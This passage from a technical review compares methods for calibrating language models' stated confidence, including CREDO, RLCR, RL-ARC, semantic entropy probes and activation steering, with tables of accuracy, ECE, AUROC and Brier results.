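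The fine-tuning is quick, but sampling 50 answers per problem took about 147 GPU-hours, while a full RLCR run took about 127. Developers can reuse those samples for other training runs on the same model. Sampling ten answers per problem takes about 32 GPU-hours.

### CREDO: reading the confidence from two tokens

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this clustering to having the model write its confidence as text. Sampling that text adds noise to the confidence. If the model writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 half the time for the same answer, its average Brier penalty is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. Sampling also prevents gradients from passing through the written number, so training can only reward or penalize the number afterwards.

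Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model solves the problem, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and reaches a slot for its confidence. Software reads the probabilities of the two tokens at that point and calculates

$$c=\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high})+P(\text{low})}=\sigma(z_{\text{high}}-z_{\text{low}}),$$

where *z* stands for a token's logit. The result can be any number between 0 and 1, and it is the same every time for the same text. Training minimizes (*c* − *t*)², with the same mixed target as DCPO but a squared penalty, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues to train the answers.

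Every rollout now provides a gradient, even if the model has never expressed low confidence. At a confidence of 0.95 and an average target of 0.50, the gradient on the difference between the logits is about 0.043, compared with 0.002 for the rare number in the earlier example. The size of the training steps also depends on how much weight each method gives its calibration loss. CREDO can still learn slowly if *c* starts near 0 or 1, because its gradient shrinks there.

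CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers. In training, it gives more weight to rollouts whose results are surprising given that confidence, such as wrong answers with high confidence.

The table shows averages over three training runs of Qwen3-8B, with separate models for mathematics and programming.

| Method | Accuracy, math | ECE, math | AUROC, math | Accuracy, code | ECE, code | AUROC, code |
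|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO's gain in math AUROC is large, and its accuracy gain in math also held up over the three runs. In code, its accuracy lead over training for correctness is about the size of the variation between CREDO's runs, and RLCR's ECE was almost as good as CREDO's.

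CREDO still had the lowest ECE when Fan and colleagues tested the math models on code and the code models on math. The math models' ECE on code was 0.138 with CREDO, 0.228 with RLCR and 0.330 with DCPO. The code models' ECE on math was 0.117, 0.170 and 0.205, respectively. A model can work through and check problems in both subjects, so these tests don't show how CREDO would do on obscure facts, where CalibSFT left the largest errors.

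A finer scale also helps users who accept only answers above a confidence cutoff, because each distinct confidence value allows one cutoff. CREDO produced 372 distinct values in math and 932 in code, while the other trained models produced between 10 and 22. In code, DCPO gave its highest value to half of all answers, so no cutoff could select only the top quarter. When each math model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, CREDO got 98.6% right, DCPO 95.8% and RLCR 95.2%.

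### What the controls show

Fan and colleagues took CREDO apart to find out which changes mattered. The table shows the results for one training run on math.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| Without the written analysis | 70.9% | 0.096 | 0.902 |
| Without extra weight for surprising results | 72.1% | 0.122 | 0.904 |
| Two tokens, trained only through rewards | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
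| Ordinary digits, trained by regression | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 |
| Correctness training plus a separate classifier | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |

Replacing either the two tokens or the regression ruined calibration. The version with ordinary digits did worst of all, even though its confidence was the probability-weighted average of the possible numbers, which has no sampling noise and gives a direct gradient. Writing confidence as sampled text therefore can't be the whole explanation. Digits may be harder to retrain because they already have other uses.

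The last row shows that the classifier came close to CREDO on ECE and AUROC, so much of CREDO's calibration can be achieved without it. CREDO's advantage is clearer in accuracy, but some of that may come from the choice of settings, since those used in the main experiments were also the most accurate of those tried on the same tests.

Both groups also tested whether sampling loses information that the model has. They took models trained to write their confidence as a number and read the probabilities of the digits instead. In Fan and colleagues' math tests, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 for the correctness-trained model and from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR. Wang and colleagues found a gain for RLCR from 0.824 to 0.836. ECE barely changed in any of these cases. Sampling therefore loses some information about which answers are right, but reading the probabilities doesn't fix overconfidence.

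Wang and colleagues' main control keeps the reward the same and changes only the starting model. It shows that the starting model matters, but not that the wider spread of confidence values is the reason. They compared balanced and unbalanced fine-tuning data only before reinforcement learning. Balancing raised the effective number of confidence values from 3 to 30, yet the unbalanced version had a slightly better AUROC (0.817 against 0.799) and Brier score. CalibSFT also helped when the model could only choose between "low", "medium" and "high", raising RLCR's math AUROC from 0.736 to 0.796. Some of the benefit probably comes from teaching the model what its confidence should depend on, however many values it uses.

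The two explanations are compatible. A reward can teach a model only about numbers that it writes. CalibSFT makes the model write more of them, and CREDO removes the need to write them. Nobody has combined the two methods or compared them under the same conditions. Both were tested on MATH-500 and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2026, where CREDO had the higher AUROC (0.93 to 0.97, against 0.90 to 0.92 for RLCR with CalibSFT) and RLCR with CalibSFT had the lower ECE (0.04 to 0.12, against 0.05 to 0.17). CalibSFT is more convenient for readers because the response includes the number, whereas with CREDO the software has to display it.

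### Conflicting retests of RLCR

Comparisons between papers are risky here because the same methods can rank differently in different papers. Three groups each trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and with DCPO on math problems from the DeepScaleR collection.

| Math results reported by | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
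| Wang and colleagues | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |

DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR in two of the papers, one of them by DCPO's developers, and a clearly higher ECE in the third. The AUROC results conflict in the opposite direction, with RLCR ahead in Wang and colleagues' tests and DCPO slightly ahead in Fan and colleagues'. Chance probably doesn't explain these conflicts, since both groups repeated their runs and found much smaller differences between them. The papers used different prompts, test sets and training settings. For example, Fan and colleagues had the model analyze its uncertainty before stating a number.

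The retests also gave conflicting results on whether RLCR makes models less accurate. Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss. In math tests, Fan and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR were 2.4 points less accurate than models trained for correctness alone, while Wang and colleagues found they were 1.2 points more accurate.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found losses of 0.6 to 7.4 points on math with three models. Their remedy has the model state a second confidence, *c*ᵣ, in its reasoning, alongside the confidence in its answer, *c*ₐ. It subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

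$$\lambda_1(c_a-c_r)^2\ \text{ if the answer is right},\qquad \lambda_2\,c_r^2\ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

A right answer scores highest when both confidences are high, and a wrong answer scores highest when both are low. The general questions in the table cover science, common sense and facts.

| Model | Math accuracy, correctness only | Math accuracy, RLCR | Math accuracy, RL-ARC | ECE on general questions, RLCR | ECE on general questions, RL-ARC |
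|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy on two models and lowered ECE on all three. On general questions, AUROC rose only for Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69, so the other two models improved mostly in their overall level of confidence.

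The extra penalty may lower that level by design. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and both weights are 1, the total reward is highest when the model states 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. RL-ARC's reward is therefore not proper and favors underconfidence, which helps on hard questions but could hurt on easy ones. In Lee and Lee's breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty on wrong answers alone lowered ECE on general questions from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty on right answers alone gave 0.21.

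No experiment with these methods used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. CREDO had the best calibration and accuracy in math at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is weak evidence that it may also work on larger models, but LLaMA-2-70B is almost nine times the size of the largest model tested.

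## Changing activations inside the model while it runs

Open weights also let researchers work on a model without training it. As a language model runs, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations or the token's hidden state. LLaMA-2-70B has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token. Anyone who runs the model can read these numbers to estimate its uncertainty, or alter what it writes by changing them before the next layer uses them.

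### Reading uncertainty from LLaMA-2-70B

A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if another model judges that each implies the other.
3. Take the share *p*ₖ of answers in each group and calculate

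$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

If all ten answers mean "Paris", the entropy is zero, even if the model phrases them differently. The entropy is 1.03 if the answers split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, and 2.30 if they have ten different meanings.

This takes ten extra answers per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether a simple probe could predict the result from a single answer. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability:

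$$P(\text{high entropy})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

They trained each probe on 1,000 to 2,000 questions, each labelled as having high or low entropy. Training these probes doesn't require correct answers, unlike the probes that Kapoor and colleagues trained on graded answers. For LLaMA-2-70B, the probe read five neighboring layers late in the network, at the end of the model's answer.

When the models gave short answers, the probes identified high-entropy questions with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. They did almost as well using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

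Users care more about whether an answer is wrong than about entropy. On questions like those in training, entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness, and on new question sets they did better. Their AUROC on the new sets was higher by 0.079 for LLaMA-2-70B with short answers, 0.022 for LLaMA-2-70B with full sentences, and 0.062 for Llama-3-70B, which was tested only with full sentences. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on correctness can learn shortcuts that work only on its training set, such as recognizing a subject in which the model is weak.

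Another test makes it less likely that the entropy probes rely on such shortcuts. Giving LLaMA-2-7B a passage containing the answer lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data contained no such passages.

Sampling ten answers still detected errors better than the probes did. The probes also miss mistakes that a model makes every time, because semantic entropy is low in those cases. A probe outputs the probability of high entropy, not of an error, so using it as a confidence score would require some graded answers to calibrate it.

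### How a model produces its stated confidence

The probes show that LLaMA-2-70B's activations contain useful information about its uncertainty. How the model produces its written confidence number determines whether the number reflects that information. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might work it out while answering and retrieve it later.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for one of ten confidence categories, and it ends with "Confidence:". A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the request for confidence. If the model works out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations in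 the direction of higher or lower confidence should not affect the confidence it reports.

The researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting the direction in which activations differ between high- and low-confidence answers. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, where the model is about to write its confidence, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the colon just before the answer.

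Three further experiments support the idea that the model stores its confidence and retrieves it later:

- The researchers overwrote the answer's activations with averages, which drove stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in one layer, brought back part of the confidence. Restoring the next token did nothing.
- They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, and stated confidence fell. Copying from another high-confidence answer caused no such fall.
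- They stopped the final colon from drawing on particular parts of a shorter prompt. Blocking the line break changed the confidence number in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking the question and answer changed it no more often than the control did.

These effects are partial, so the model probably has other ways to produce the same number. With the longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information also travels through the more than 100 tokens in between. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and, with some exceptions, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

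Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained another 38%. The researchers call stated confidence a sophisticated self-evaluation, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

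In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) report that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie along directions at right angles to each other in three open-weight models. Moving the activations along one of these directions leaves the other signal unchanged. Steering can therefore lower a model's stated confidence without making that confidence depend more on whether the answer is right.

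### Finding the components behind high numbers

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answered each question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. The main question set was PopQA, with 14,267 factual questions.

To trace the cause of a high number, they needed a quantity that they could calculate before the model wrote anything. They compared the average logit of six high numbers with that of six low ones:

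$$L=\frac16\sum_{c\in\{70,75,80,85,90,99\}} z_c\;-\;\frac16\sum_{c\in\{0,10,15,20,25,30\}} z_c$$

A higher *L* means a stronger preference for high numbers. Subtracting the second average cancels any change that shifts all the logits equally. Changes in *L* correlated with changes in stated confidence, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

Next, Zhao and colleagues took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer with the true one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model's confidence rose for some questions but fell sharply for others, and they used the questions where it fell to search for the source of overconfidence.

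The fall had little to do with truth. The table shows Qwen's results with other replacements. The examples are for a question about someone's occupation, which the model had wrongly answered with "architect".

| Replacement for the wrong answer | Example | Average change in *L* |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
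| Unrelated words of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Any replacement lowered the preference for high numbers by about the same amount. The researchers conclude that the model is confident in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar bias when they moved an answer from the model's message to the user's. In this experiment the replacement stayed in the model's message, so changing the answer was enough to lower confidence.

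To find the components responsible, Zhao and colleagues scored every connection in the model. A connection from component *a* to component *b* gets a high score if *a*'s output differs between the two prompts and *L* is sensitive to what *b* receives:

$$\text{score}(a\to b)=\bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{original}}-\text{out}_a^{\text{replaced}}\bigr)\cdot\overline{\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{in}_b}}$$

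The bar stands for an average over five points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component.

The 3,000 highest-scoring connections make up less than 0.6% of the total in each model, but removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and about eight of the top ten were the same for all three question sets tested. In Qwen, nearly all of them were feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In Llama, they also included two attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

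### Better confidence or just lower numbers?

Zhao and colleagues then changed the outputs of the top ten components at the last token before the confidence number. They tried two interventions:

- Mean ablation replaces each component's output with a fixed average, taken from prompts with replaced answers. Every question gets the same values.
- Steering subtracts a fixed overconfidence direction from each output, scaled by a strength α, and leaves the rest of the output in place.

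The table shows the results on PopQA. The last column gives the Brier score each model would get by always stating its average accuracy.

| Model and intervention | ECE | Brier score | Brier, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, steering at 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, steering at 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.141 |
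| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, steering at 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, steering at 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.160 |

Mean ablation removed 97% of Llama's calibration error, but Llama seems to have answered only about 20% of the questions correctly. Before ablation, its average stated confidence was 77% and its ECE was 0.570, about the gap between 77% and 20%. The temperature scaling result is consistent with the same accuracy. Scaling can lower these confidences only as far as 50%, and it left an ECE of 0.302, about the gap between 50% and 20%.

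At 20% accuracy, always stating 20% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.160, and mean ablation scored 0.161. The intervention therefore lowered Llama's average confidence to about the right level, but its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is probably because mean ablation gives the ten components the same output for every question, which erases any information they carried about a particular answer.

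Steering at a strength of 0.5 gave a calibration error (ECE) of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. That Brier score was clearly better than a constant confidence would get, so some information about individual answers must have survived. Raising the strength to 0.6 lowered ECE to 0.020 but brought the Brier score back up to 0.161, so it removed most of that information. Choosing the strength by ECE alone would therefore select 0.6, the worse setting.

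Qwen shows the same pattern. Steering at 0.5 cut its ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and its score was 0.011 better than a constant confidence would get. At 0.8, ECE and the Brier score were both 0.170, which is what a model with 17% accuracy would get by stating 0% confidence every time. The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unclear whether steering made either model better at separating right answers from wrong ones or only preserved some of its existing ability to do so.

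Steering worked less well on the other question sets. On NQ-Open, the temperature-scaling results suggest accuracies of about 20% for Qwen and 25% for Llama. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would then produce Brier scores of about 0.16 and 0.19. The best steering scored 0.159 and 0.199, so it did no better than this constant confidence. On MMLU, steering lowered Llama's Brier score only from 0.265 to 0.242.

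Platt scaling, which adjusts the confidence number after the model has written it, had a lower ECE than either intervention in all four of the paper's comparisons. For Qwen on NQ-Open, its ECE was 0.016, against 0.103 for the best steering. Platt scaling needs graded answers, but the interventions also need some questions with known answers. Zhao and colleagues compared steering strengths on the same questions they used for the final results. They present their method as a complement to such rescaling, and so far it has been most useful for explaining where the model's high confidence numbers come from.

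The paper also tests Qwen2.5-7B, whose original ECE was 0.647 on PopQA and 0.626 on NQ-Open. Steering at 0.6 lowered these to 0.068 and 0.109. Mean ablation lowered ECE to 0.155 on PopQA but only to 0.615 on NQ-Open. The paper gives no Brier scores for this model, so these reductions could again come from uniformly low confidence scores.

Neither intervention can change the answer, because the model has already written it. Zhao and colleagues did not test for other side effects, such as changes in text the model writes after the number. A new prompt could also require a new search for components. With three other wordings of the confidence question, six to eight of Qwen's top ten components stayed the same.

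### Adding doubt only where the model is unsure

Subtracting the same direction for every question cannot help the model distinguish uncertain answers from reliable ones. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, adjust the size of the change according to the model's semantic entropy. Their method changes the wording of answers rather than a confidence number, so the model might write "I'm not sure, but" before an uncertain claim.

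Researchers had Llama-3.1-70B rate how much doubt a model's answers expressed. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions that drew the most doubtful answers, did the same for the questions that drew the most assertive answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then rescaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction *r* for expressed doubt. Adding *r* to the activations made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

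For a question *x*, the method changes the hidden state to

$$h + \alpha(x)\,r,\qquad \alpha(x)=\mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{SU}(x)-\mathrm{VU}(x),\,0,\,\alpha_{\max}\bigr).$$

SU is the semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and VU is the doubt the answers express. If SU is 0.8 and VU is 0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the method pushes the model to express more doubt, up to the limit α_max. If the answers already express as much doubt as the entropy warrants, the method changes nothing. It applies the push only to answers that a separate detector flags as probably wrong.

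The table averages the results over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. A confident error is a wrong answer that expresses little doubt.

| Model | Confident errors, before | Confident errors, after | Right answers, before | Right answers, after | Refusals, before | Refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 48.5% | 46.4% | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 45.3% | 43.4% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
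| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 64.1% | 62.9% | 6.1% | 10.1% |

Confident errors fell for every model, though by a smaller proportion for Llama-3.1-70B, whose rate fell by 6.2 points. Of that drop, 2.7 points came from the model refusing to answer, and the other 3.5 came from answers that were still wrong but worded with more doubt. Correct answers fell by 1.2 points, so nearly a third of the new refusals replaced a correct answer. Most of the improvement came from PopQA, where confident errors fell from 41.4% to 28.0%, while on TriviaQA they fell only from 12.1% to 10.1%.

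The added doubt appeared mostly in incorrect responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-70B's expressed doubt rose from 0.35 to 0.44 in its incorrect responses, but only from 0.10 to 0.11 in its correct ones. Mean ablation did not produce this kind of separation in Llama-3.2-3B. Ji and colleagues don't report ECE or AUROC for the changed answers, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Zhao and colleagues.

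Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the direction of the added vector. As a control on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers added random vectors of the same size to the activations for the flagged answers.

| Confident errors, Llama-3.1-8B | Original | Random vectors | Direction for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

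On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three quarters of the reduction, so most of it came from disturbing the model whenever the detector flagged an answer. On NQ-Open and PopQA, the direction for doubt was clearly better than random vectors. A direction taken from TriviaQA worked about as well on these two sets as directions taken from the sets themselves.

The main results require sampling several answers to each question to measure semantic entropy, and Kossen and colleagues wanted to avoid this extra computation. Ji and colleagues therefore also tried predicting both kinds of uncertainty from the question alone, using probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, using these probes lowered confident errors from 32.4% to 26.8% on average, a little over half of the reduction they got with sampling. They did not report the probe or random-vector tests for the 70-billion-parameter model.
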